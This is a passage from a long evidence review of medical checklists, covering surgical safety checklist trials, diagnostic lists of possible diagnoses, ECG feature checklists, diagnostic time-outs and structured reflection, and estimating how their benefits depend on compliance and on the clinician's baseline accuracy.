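The eight-hospital study of 2009 suggests that performing the checklist properly reduces deaths by about 47% and complications by about 36%. Ontario's confidence intervals allow an overall reduction of at most about 20% in deaths and 10% in complications. If both studies are right and Leape's explanation holds, Ontario's teams performed the checklist properly in at most about 43% of operations, judging by deaths, or 28%, judging by complications. The lower limit applies unless the province's administrative records failed to capture a real fall in complications. The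 alternative is that performing the checklist properly has a smaller effect than the 2009 study suggested.

Studies of how teams use the list make such a low figure conceivable, but there are too few of them. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies, and only 38% of them described in any way how teams completed the checklist. *Beyond compliance*, a meta-analysis from 2025, pooled 13 studies and found overall compliance of 73%. Compliance was 76% for the sign-in, 61% for the time-out and 62% for the sign-out, and teams completed the whole list in 51% of cases. Overall compliance ranged from about 40% to 100% in the Ethiopian studies alone.

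Teams may be most likely to omit the checklist in emergencies. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Shrestha and Medhasi, 2026) reports an audit of patient files at a neurosurgical hospital in Nepal. The checklist was missing for 6 of 16 emergency operations (38%) in early 2023, up from 4 of 19 (21%) in early 2020. It was missing for about a quarter of planned operations in each year. The emergency numbers are small, and staff may have lost some of the forms. But only 53% of the emergency forms that did exist recorded a check of the patient's identity.

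Completed forms show only what staff wrote down. In *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit at a large hospital in Croatia. Average completeness of the forms rose from 78.3% to 94.7%. The researchers did not observe the operations, so they could not tell whether teams did more of the checks or staff only became more careful about paperwork.

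*Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reports on 207 operations observed at ten South Carolina hospitals that had joined a programme to introduce the checklist well. Observers recorded whether teams performed 12 items. Teams performed all 12 in only 13% of operations, and at least 80% of them in 47%. The hospitals chose the observers, who may have been reluctant to mark their colleagues down.

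### Better steps or better teamwork?

If using the checklist prevents complications, it should first change the care patients receive. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) looked for this sequence in data from one of the two hospitals in the Norwegian trial. The study compared 1,398 procedures done without the checklist to 2,304 done after its introduction, and counted checklist use as high quality when the team completed all three parts.

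With high-quality use of the checklist, the share of patients who received an antibiotic before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%. The drug should already be in the tissue when the surgeon cuts. Fewer patients received it late (9.8%, down from 12.5%) or not at all (27.1%, down from 33.0%), although some operations do not call for an antibiotic. Staff also used forced-air warming blankets for 42.4% of patients, up from 35.3%, to counter the drop in body temperature that anaesthesia causes, since cold patients are more prone to infection.

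The infection rate fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. After adjustment, the odds of infection were 48% lower with the checklist, 46% lower when patients had the antibiotic before the incision, and 76% lower when they had a warming blanket.

Each stage changed in the expected direction, but the changes in care look too small to account for the fall in infections. If a step multiplies a patient's risk by *k* and reaches a share *q* of patients, the overall risk is proportional to 1 − q(1 − k). Treating the odds ratios as approximate values of *k*, the extra warming would reduce infections by about 7% and the better antibiotic timing by about 5%. Together they would lower the infection rate from 7.4% to about 6.5%, a drop only a quarter as large as the one observed.

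The rest must be due to other items on the checklist, better teamwork, or differences between the patients. Across both hospitals, the fall in surgical-site infections was not significant.

Leape emphasises teamwork most. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), an interview for a US government patient-safety website, he describes the checklist as a way to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient. When he was a surgeon, he kept a secret checklist. The night before a big operation that he rarely did, he wrote the steps on a card and memorised them, but it never occurred to him to put the card on the wall. A private card can help a surgeon remember a step, but if the team reads the list aloud, a nurse can also notice when he has missed one.

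A surgeon told Singer's team about an anaesthetist who used to spend entire operations silent behind a screen between himself and the surgeon. The checklist made this harder because he had to speak to the others at the start.

In South Carolina, teams that observers rated higher on teamwork completed more of the checklist, as did teams whose surgeon supported it. People who already work well together may find the list easier to complete, so this doesn't show that the checklist improved their teamwork. Teams completed factual checks, such as whether the patient had received an antibiotic within an hour of the incision, more often than the prompts for conversation that should improve teamwork, such as asking the surgeon to discuss the plan.

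The 2022 review found clearer benefits for communication and safety culture than for complications and deaths. Better communication may often do too little to change what happens to patients. The difference may also arise because deaths are rare, which makes measuring them harder than asking staff how well they communicate.

### South Carolina's voluntary programme

Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* describes a voluntary twelve-step programme to help the state's hospitals use the checklist properly. Hospitals adapted the list to local conditions, tested it on a small scale, and observed and coached their teams. Fourteen hospitals, which together performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, had completed the programme by the end of 2013.

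Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues reported the results in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). In the 14 hospitals, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the state's other 44 hospitals, it went from 3.50% to 3.71%, not a significant change. The adjusted difference between the two groups' trends was 22%. The two groups had similar death rates and trends before the programme.

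A general improvement in the state's surgery cannot explain this result, because the other hospitals did not improve. But hospitals that can finish a twelve-step programme may also be better at making other improvements. Singer and colleagues found that the engagement of senior managers most distinguished the more successful hospitals from the less successful ones. PSNet's *Scaling safety* (2019) summarizes a related study in which hospitals that invested more time and money used the checklist more fully. Engaged senior managers might also have improved staffing or intensive care.

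In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate between the two sides, David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that deaths across South Carolina as a whole did not fall significantly. The published rates support this, implying a statewide death rate of about 3.45% in 2010 and 3.36% in 2013. Urbach and Dimick still wanted hospitals to keep using checklists to improve teamwork and staff satisfaction. Alex Haynes, who led the eight-hospital study, and Gawande accepted that studies like theirs may select teams that were ready to improve, but replied that even motivated teams need a tool.

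A mandate alone does not explain why the checklist helps in some hospitals and not in others. Leape thought governments should not yet impose one, but Haynes and Gawande point out that Scotland did, and gave hospitals careful support. England made the checklist mandatory without that support, and its hospitals documented it at very high rates but used it inconsistently.

### How much was left to gain?

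PSNet offers another explanation for Ontario's result. Before adopting the checklist, Ontario's hospitals already had death and complication rates about as low as hospitals in earlier studies reached with it. A checklist may have little effect on these rates when they are already that low. Gawande replied that Scotland's surgical death rate fell below 0.5% in 2011 and 2012, lower than Ontario's. That comparison is weak because the two figures may cover different mixes of operations.

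A better test would be how often teams missed the steps on the list before they adopted it. A hospital with few deaths can still give antibiotics late, and one with many deaths may follow every step but treat very sick patients. The Norwegian study recorded antibiotics and warming, and found room for improvement in both. The Ontario study didn't measure either, so it cannot show whether the province's hospitals were already taking these steps routinely.

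The same problem arose outside the operating room with a more specific list. From 2004, Peter Pronovost and colleagues worked with intensive care units in Michigan to prevent infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. Staff had to wash their hands, cover the patient with a full sterile drape, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines the patient no longer needed. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, so some units still had infections.

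The Michigan hospitals did much more than hand out a list. PSNet's *In Conversation with...Peter J. Pronovost, MD, PhD* (2010) credits the fall to checklists and other interventions together. Leape writes that to take part, a hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter promising to meet the team regularly. Each team had to include a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader, and all of them had to agree to collect data. The teams trained for five months before they began.

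England tried to repeat the result in a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use over 20 months, but Julian Bion and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections, which the English health service had been working to reduce for years. Groups of units joined the programme at different times, and the decline did not speed up after their training. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care fell in parallel.

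England's experience does not show that the Michigan steps are useless, since English units may already have been adopting them. But it is easy to credit a programme with a trend that was already under way. The original Michigan study had no control group, so some of the large fall in infections it reported may also have had other causes.

### A list for emergencies

A simulation can test a checklist's content without waiting for rare deaths. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled half of its emergencies with a set of crisis checklists and half from memory, in random order. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

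Each team worked both with and without the lists, so differences in skill or teamwork between teams cannot explain the result. This is strong evidence that a list can remind trained people of steps they would otherwise forget under stress. But the researchers scored treatment steps, not outcomes in real patients, and the teams knew when they had a list.

A team facing a cardiac arrest also has a reason to pick up a list, because it knows it needs help. The ordinary surgical checklist interrupts people who believe everything is in order, which is when they are most tempted to tick boxes without checking.

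### The wrong operation, correctly performed

The crisis trial and the Norwegian data on antibiotics suggest that checklists can catch forgotten steps. The surgical checklist can catch failures to communicate if team members speak and listen. A crisis checklist can also supply some knowledge the team lacks, such as a drug dose. These lists mostly can't correct faulty reasoning, at least when it happened before the patient arrived in the operating room.

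Shrestha and Medhasi describe two surgical errors in Nepal of the kind a checklist should catch. One patient was due to have thyroid surgery, but surgeons removed her uterus. Another needed surgery on his left leg and had it on his right. In both cases the patient's records would have contradicted the team's plan, so a proper check of identity, procedure and site could have stopped the operation.

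Suppose a surgeon misreads a scan and wrongly decides to remove the thyroid. The patient's name, the consent form, the mark on the neck and the operating schedule would all agree, because they all follow from that decision. The team could complete every item on the checklist perfectly and still remove a healthy thyroid. A question about the imaging might raise a doubt, but the team only has to confirm that the scan is available, not that the surgeon has read it correctly.

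The timing makes it even harder to challenge the decision to operate. The surgeon may have made it weeks earlier in a clinic, using information that the nurse and the anaesthetist have never seen. When the time-out takes place, the patient is already unconscious and the team is ready to start. A nurse can point out that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg, but would need both medical knowledge and confidence to say that neither leg needs an operation.

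## Do lists of possible diagnoses prevent missed diagnoses?

Doctors can use a diagnostic checklist to question a diagnosis, which a surgical team cannot do with its own checklist. Ely and colleagues argue that most missed diagnoses happen because the doctor never considered the right disease. If so, reading a list that includes the disease should prevent many of them.

### Three kinds of diagnostic checklist

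In 2011 Ely and colleagues proposed three kinds of checklist: a general checklist for the diagnostic process, lists of possible diagnoses for particular complaints, and checklists of pitfalls for a single disease or injury. Their pitfall checklist for ankle injuries lists tests to perform and injuries doctors often miss, including a torn Achilles tendon and a break near the knee in the thinner lower-leg bone.

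Ely, a family physician, wrote lists of possible diagnoses for 46 complaints and revised them over two years of use in his clinic. Covering every complaint would have taken thousands of lists, so he aimed to cover 99% of the patients who are hard to diagnose. He wanted each list to include the cause for at least 99% of patients with that complaint. He kept the lists short by grouping diseases, so "pneumonia" is one entry rather than one for each bacterium. He put the most common causes in primary care first, although he had little data to support the order.

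The doctor takes the history, examines the patient and forms a working diagnosis before turning to the list for the complaint. For each entry, the doctor can ask another question, repeat part of the examination, order a test or decide to do nothing. Ely and colleagues give a sample note for the medical record of a patient with chest pain, in which the doctor considers a clot in the lung and rejects it, judging that further tests and false alarms would carry more risk for this patient than missing a clot.

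### With and without the answer on the list

No list can include every disease, so a list's value depends partly on what happens when the right diagnosis is missing from it. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, all played by the same actor. For each patient, the student watched a 30-second video, chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a recording of the heart sounds, and had to interpret the results. They then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

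The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Thirty students had no help. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The remaining 29 had the same instruction and a printed list of 17 causes of breathlessness. The list had two versions, each with the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned the students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

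| Help given | Student wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis right | Mean confidence | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not recorded | 0.49 | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to list alternatives | 0.69 | 0.53 | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List containing the right diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.75 | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List lacking the right diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.43 | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

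Only the list that contained the right diagnosis changed accuracy significantly. After adjustment for case difficulty, it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). The list without the right diagnosis lowered adjusted accuracy by 3 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9). Chance could explain both this loss and the small gain from the instruction.

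Students wrote down three or four diagnoses per patient with or without the printed list, but the list changed which diseases they wrote down. This may explain why the instruction to list alternatives achieved so little on its own, since students without the printed list can write down only the diseases that come to mind.

Students often considered the right diagnosis but rejected it. Those who had only the instruction wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in 53%, so they rejected it in about 16%. Even when the printed list contained the right diagnosis, students chose a wrong one in a quarter of cases. They never wrote the right one down in 11% of cases, and wrote it down but chose another in about 14%.

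Ely and colleagues had worried that diagnostic lists would lead to needless tests. In the Berlin study, students in every group ordered about 22 to 24 of the 30 tests, and the tests they chose were equally relevant across groups. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because the tests cost nothing and students without a list already ordered most of them.

With either version of the list, students were about 10 points more confident than students without help, after adjustment for difficulty and for whether they were right. Without help, mean confidence was 59 and 49% of diagnoses were right. When the list lacked the answer, mean confidence was 68 and 43% were right, so the gap grew from 10 points to 25. The gap is only a rough measure of calibration because students did not rate their confidence as a probability. When the list contained the answer, confidence and accuracy matched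 well, at 73 and 75%. But a doctor with a real patient does not know whether the list contains the answer, so an incomplete list may make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

### How often must the list contain the answer?

Suppose that a list contains the right diagnosis with probability *p*. If the Berlin results hold, the expected accuracy of someone who uses it is:

accuracy = 0.75p + 0.43(1 − p) = 0.43 + 0.32p

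Once *p* passes about 0.19, this exceeds the 0.49 that students achieved without help. Above about 0.31, it also exceeds the 0.53 they achieved with the instruction alone. On these figures, even a poor list is worth using, and a list that met the 99% target would bring accuracy close to 0.75.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm an incomplete list does, which the experiment measured imprecisely. With the adjusted estimates, a gain of 23 points and a loss of 3, the threshold for a list to be better than no help falls to about 0.12. If the true loss were 15 points, it would rise to about 0.39. If an incomplete list did no harm, any list that sometimes contained the answer would help.

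The formula also treats *p* as the same for every patient, but a list is most likely to contain common diseases, which doctors often diagnose correctly without it. In Berlin, 91% of diagnoses for the patient with pneumonia were right, so a list could add little. A list could contain the cause of breathlessness for 99% of patients and still omit many of the rare diseases that doctors miss. A longer list would raise *p* but also take more time and offer the doctor more wrong answers.

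A further limit is that the students were right only about half the time. An experienced doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. Let *a* again be the share of cases that the doctor gets right without the list. Let *c* be the catch rate when the list contains the answer and *s* the spoil rate when it does not. If a complete list spoils nothing and an incomplete one catches nothing, the list breaks even at:

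p = a·s / [(1 − a)c + a·s]

The rise from 0.49 to 0.75 implies a catch rate of about 51% (0.26/0.51), and the fall from 0.49 to 0.43 implies a spoil rate of about 12% (0.06/0.49). At the same rates, a doctor who is right 90% of the time would gain about 5 percentage points when the list contains the answer and lose about 11 when it does not. The list would then have to contain the right diagnosis more than about 68% of the time to help this doctor, so a list that contained it half the time would make the doctor less accurate even though it would help the students.

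Nobody knows whether those rates apply to experienced doctors, who may be harder to mislead than students but whose errors may be harder to correct. Kämmer and colleagues used typical cases, which the students probably found difficult because they lacked knowledge. Doctors more often need help with a patient whose disease resembles another one.

### A trial in real clinics

Only a trial with real patients can test these assumptions directly. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of studies from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), includes a University of Iowa pilot in which primary care physicians used slightly modified versions of Ely's differential diagnosis lists. They did not make significantly fewer errors. Fourteen physicians and 100 patients took part, in an emergency department and a same-day clinic.

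The researchers randomly assigned seven physicians to use the lists and seven to work as usual. A physician with a list first examined the patient and stated a diagnosis and a plan. The physician then read the whole list aloud from a card, usually in front of the patient, and reported any change of mind. In earlier use, reading aloud had prompted patients to volunteer useful information. The lists averaged 22 diagnoses and took 80 seconds to read.

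A month later, the researchers used medical records and telephone calls to identify diagnostic errors and found 17. The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with the lists and 17.8% for those without them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.46).

Reading the list corrected only one diagnosis. A physician had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, but after reading the list blamed two of the patient's medicines, and the swelling went away when the patient stopped taking them. One correction among the 53 patients in the checklist group lowers the error rate by about 2 percentage points, while the observed difference between the groups was almost 7. The rest may be due to chance, but physicians who knew they would soon have to read a list may also have thought harder beforehand. They named an average of 4.3 possible diagnoses before reading it, compared with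 3.4 in the other group.

The trial was far too small to show whether the lists prevent missed diagnoses. The researchers calculated that they would need 230 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 10%. In the emergency department, the error rate was 19.1% with the lists and 45.0% without them. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison was unplanned and was between three physicians and two. The researchers also counted ten patients they could not reach as correctly diagnosed. Eight of these were in the usual-care group, so the trial may have missed errors there. Some recorded errors may not have been errors, such as a cold that later developed into sinusitis.

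No physician in the trial abandoned a right diagnosis after reading the list, and the lists prompted an extra test for only one patient. This is encouraging, but physicians had the right diagnosis before reading the list for only about 45 patients. With so few cases, the true rate of abandoning a right diagnosis could still be 6% or 7%, which could cancel the lists' benefit for a doctor who is usually right.

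### Lists of features instead of diseases

The most favourable experiments used a different kind of content checklist, which lists the features to examine on an ECG. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, tested one on 15 cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years of experience reading ECGs. The steps were to calculate the heart rate, scan the whole strip for the rhythm, consider whether each chamber was enlarged, look for signs of poor blood supply and check the timing intervals.

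The fellows read 12 difficult ECGs in their usual way, then checked six of their readings without the list and the other six with it. They corrected a net 3 of 148 errors (2%) without the list and a net 26 of 134 (19%) with it.

Sibbald and colleagues also reported how many readings got worse, which few studies of checklists do. When the fellows took a second look with the list, 19 of 89 readings improved and 4 got worse. Without the list, 8 improved and 7 got worse, so a second look alone was almost as likely to do harm as good. Improvements were more common with the list and harm was not, but the fellows always did the checklist round second and on different ECGs, so practice or easier errors might explain part of the difference.

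One comparison from this experiment overstates the checklist's benefit. The 2022 systematic review *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, reports that errors fell from 279 to 70, or by about three-quarters, but the first total covers about twice as many initial readings as the second. In initial readings alone, the fellows made 1.58 errors per ECG when reading as usual. On a further set of six ECGs, when they knew they would use the checklist, they made about 1.07 errors per ECG, calculated from the published totals. The error rate therefore fell by about a third.

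In a later, better-designed experiment, 16 cardiology residents read 12 ECGs each (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015, *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*). They checked half of their readings with a similar list and half after simply being told to check, in random order. They had made about 1.5 errors per ECG. With the list, they corrected 0.27 errors per ECG, or roughly 18%, which is close to the earlier result. Without it, they corrected 0.04.

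The researchers also tracked the residents' eye movements. With the list, residents' eyes rested on an average of 88 points instead of 52, and on more of the 12 electrical views that make up an ECG. They also spent 32 seconds checking instead of 21, so the extra time alone may explain the benefit.

AHRQ reports a related experiment in which internal medicine residents who examined a heart simulator raised their accuracy from 46% to 51% with a checklist, but only if they could gather more information while using it. A doctor who works through a list relying on remembered findings may repeat the original misperception.

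Such a list works only where someone can say in advance which features matter. Sibbald and colleagues suggest that it suits reading ECGs and chest X-rays and examining the heart, but not diagnosing a patient who complains of general fatigue.

### Content against process

In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 61 trainees to a content checklist of ECG features, a process checklist about cognitive bias, or a plain instruction to check carefully. Each trainee read 20 ECGs. The final number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

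The trainees changed 97 of their 1,220 readings (8%). These averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 afterwards, so the trainees introduced almost as many errors as they corrected.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, but the experiments differed in several ways. The 2013 ECGs were harder, with the fellows making 1.58 errors per ECG, compared with 0.60 for the experienced trainees in 2019. The 2019 trainees also practised with their checklist before the test, so they may have used it during the first reading and left fewer errors to correct on the second. With only about 20 trainees in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

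Sibbald and colleagues chose half of the ECGs to provoke two of the biases that the process checklist named, which should have been ideal conditions for it. Some came with a note suggesting a wrong diagnosis, and others showed two problems, so that a reader might stop after finding the first. The trainees made 0.67 errors per ordinary ECG, 1.08 per ECG with a misleading note and 1.82 per ECG with two problems. Trainees with the process checklist did no better on these ECGs than the other trainees, perhaps because someone who suspects that they have stopped too early still has to find the second problem.

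A process checklist also takes time. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, gave 88 final-year medical students a 30-minute test of clinical judgement. About half had learned a four-part checklist covering threats to life, alternative diagnoses, the evidence, and influences such as tiredness. These students scored higher than the others in the first half of the test, with a median of 9.15 out of 15 compared with 8.18, but not in the second half or overall. Some said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest. The researchers had not planned to analyse the two halves separately, so the early benefit needs confirmation.

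### Reviews and newer trials

In the wider literature, Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist reduced diagnostic errors. Seven reported an improvement, six did not and one had mixed results. As with the surgical checklist, studies with weaker designs were more likely to report an improvement. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported a significant one, compared with two of the six randomised trials.

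One of the positive studies came from ordinary practice. In one subgroup of patients, diagnostic accuracy was 94.8% when doctors used a checklist for abdominal pain and 82% when they did not. The researchers worked from past records, so the doctors who used the checklist and the patients they saw may have differed from the others.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues concluded that checklists of concrete tasks looked more promising than those aimed at thinking. Five of the seven studies of task checklists were positive, compared with four of the ten studies of the other kind. But Sibbald's group carried out four of those five positive studies and used essentially the same ECG checklist in three of them, so the pattern may reflect one good checklist for a well-defined task.

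Two later trials also found no significant benefit. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, randomly assigned 36 senior trainees in jaw and facial surgery in Peshawar to diagnose ten written cases with or without lists of possible diagnoses. The trainees with the lists made slightly fewer errors, but with 18 people in each group, the trial could have detected only a large benefit. In the same project, fourth-year trainees made significantly fewer errors than first-year trainees, which fits the idea that knowledge matters more than reminders.

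In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) studied 31 paediatricians in the Balearic Islands. Each read ten children's ECGs, five of which showed signs of a condition that can cause sudden death. Paediatricians given a checklist of ten ECG findings detected 72.5% of these, compared with 79.2% for those without it. The checklist group correctly cleared 83.3% of the other ECGs, compared with 79.7% for the group without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports 140 readings without the checklist but 155 referral decisions for that group.

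The checklist in this trial paired each ECG finding with the conditions that might cause it. It left out one of the five dangerous conditions in the test, frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart.

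## Does stopping to reconsider improve a diagnosis?

A list of possible diagnoses can leave out the correct one. A diagnostic time-out provides no list, so its result depends on what the doctor already knows.

### What a time-out involves

*Developing, pilot testing, and refining requirements for 3 EHR-integrated interventions* (Garber, Garabedian and colleagues, 2023) describes a time-out for the general medical wards of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A clinician can take one at the bedside or away from it. A pocket card suggests times to take one, such as when a patient arrives from another hospital, consultants disagree, a treatment does not work as expected, or the patient doubts the diagnosis.

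The card has five steps. The clinician first names the working diagnosis, then identifies what does not fit it, such as an unexplained symptom or a conflicting test result. Third, the clinician considers alternatives, including an unusual form of a common disease, two diseases at once, a complication of treatment, and any dangerous condition not yet ruled out. Fourth, the clinician looks for gaps in the work so far, perhaps by reviewing the history again with the patient and family or ordering another test. Finally, the clinician tells the patient how uncertain the diagnosis is and records this in the notes. In tests with 18 clinicians and simulated cases, the time-out took two to three minutes.

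Methods for getting a doctor to reconsider a diagnosis vary in how much they require. The simplest is an instruction to slow down or look again. A mnemonic such as SLOW adds a few general questions. The most demanding is structured reflection, also called deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor does the same for each alternative before choosing.

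Alter's mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia shows how this could help. He could have listed his patient's rapid breathing and acidic blood as findings that supported pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray as an expected finding that was missing. Aspirin poisoning would explain both the symptoms and the lack of a shadow, and she had mentioned taking aspirin. But as a hospital doctor told Garber and colleagues, "you can't think of what you're not thinking about". Alter would have had to think of aspirin poisoning himself, because nothing in the procedure suggests it.

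### More time and a second look

Extra time alone seems to do little for diagnostic accuracy. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 computer-based cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but the careful group got 45.0% right and the quick group 44.5%.

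The researchers compared two successive year groups instead of assigning residents at random, so a difference in ability between the years could have hidden a small benefit. In both groups, residents spent 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right, probably because they found those cases harder.

Reconsidering a finished diagnosis worked slightly better. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, had 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, diagnose 16 written cases quickly, then reconsider every case and keep or change the diagnosis. The residents averaged 97 seconds per case the first time and 17 seconds the second, and changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses.

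The residents corrected 16 of the 436 diagnoses that had been wrong or only partly right (a catch rate of 3.7%) and spoiled 3 of the 309 that had been right (a spoil rate of 1.0%). Accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.2%. Most of the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. According to the paper's results, residents changed 18% of the completely wrong diagnoses, whether or not the new answer was right, but its discussion gives 18% as the share of incorrect diagnoses that they correctly revised.

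At these rates, a second look helps only doctors who are right less than about 79% of the time. A doctor who is right 90% of the time would get about five fewer diagnoses right per 1,000 cases. These estimates are rough, because the rate at which a second look turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one comes from only three diagnoses.

Monteiro and colleagues think the residents lacked knowledge. Those who could diagnose a case had mostly done so the first time, and the others could not find the answer by thinking again. One result supports this view. Half the residents could reread the whole case during the second look, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate. However, 17 seconds is hardly enough time to reason through a difficult case, so the experiment may be weak evidence about longer reconsideration.

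### Four general questions

The SLOW mnemonic is meant to guide doctors as they reconsider a diagnosis. S stands for "Sure?", L for "Look, Lacking, Link", O for "Opposite" and W for "Worst case scenario". Each prompt targets particular biases. Considering the opposite, for example, should counter anchoring on the first diagnosis.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW in a randomised online trial with doctors and medical students. They wrote ten short cases, each designed to trigger a specific bias. The SLOW group had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, and the control group got 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer right answers with SLOW to 0.45 more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

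The trial had serious weaknesses. The researchers wanted about 168 participants and recruited 300, but about three-quarters quit early or gave unusable answers. These losses came after random assignment, so the participants left in the two groups may have differed in patience or ability. The SLOW group did not take significantly longer than the control group, which suggests that some participants clicked through the prompts without thinking. A visible timer, included to create urgency, may have encouraged this.

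Some of the cases also required specific knowledge. Only one participant solved the case on base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a condition is. Someone who does not know how to combine a test result with the frequency of a disease will probably not work it out just from seeing the prompt "Sure?".

O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 other doctors and students as they thought aloud about the cases. Even with SLOW they seldom changed an answer, but many of those who had made errors added precautions to their plans after considering the opposite. A patient like the ranger would be safer if the doctor arranged a second blood test, even if the doctor still believed that the pain was muscular. The trial counted only right answers, so it could not detect this kind of benefit. The interviews cannot show that SLOW caused the added precautions.

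### Listing the evidence

Structured reflection has better results, but they depend on how complex the case is. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) asked 42 residents in northeastern Brazil to diagnose 16 simple and complex cases, some by pattern recognition and others by reflection. Reflection made no significant difference overall or in the simple cases, but it improved accuracy in the complex ones.

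Reflection should help more as cases get harder, because doctors make more errors that it could catch, but only up to a point. In the hardest cases, the doctor may not know the disease at all. Reflection should therefore help most when the doctor knows the disease but something in the case points to a different one.

Monteiro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Residents corrected some of their errors when they reconsidered, but the experimenters had induced most of those errors. The experimenters had also chosen which cases the residents could revise, whereas nobody can pick out the misleading cases for a doctor in a clinic.

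Results with students are mixed. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, 186 students diagnosed cases either from first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that novices may reason step by step even when asked for a first impression, which would leave little difference between the groups.

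In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who reflected when diagnosing skin diseases were substantially more accurate than those who did not. This is surprising, because doctors diagnose skin diseases largely by sight. Reflection did not significantly change the students' confidence or calibration, so their confidence was no better a guide to which of their diagnoses were still wrong.

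Reflection also takes far longer than simply pausing, and a doctor could not do it for every patient. In one experiment that Monteiro and colleagues cite, participants needed two hours to diagnose 16 written cases, using a structured procedure for half of them.

### What the pooled results mean

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal et al., 2022) combined 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. It included any tool meant to improve a clinician's reasoning at work, so its result covers checklists as well as reflection. Results varied widely between studies (I² = 70%). Removing three studies that had trained participants with the tool beforehand reduced I² to 38%. In the remaining studies, participants diagnosed slightly more accurately with a tool than without one. The effect size, Hedges' g, was 0.20, with a 95% confidence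 interval from 0.10 to 0.29.

Hedges' g makes it possible to combine tests that use different scales:

g = J × (mean score with the tool − mean score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much scores differ between people in the same group, and *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.20 means that the average person with the tool does better than about 58% of people without it, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect.

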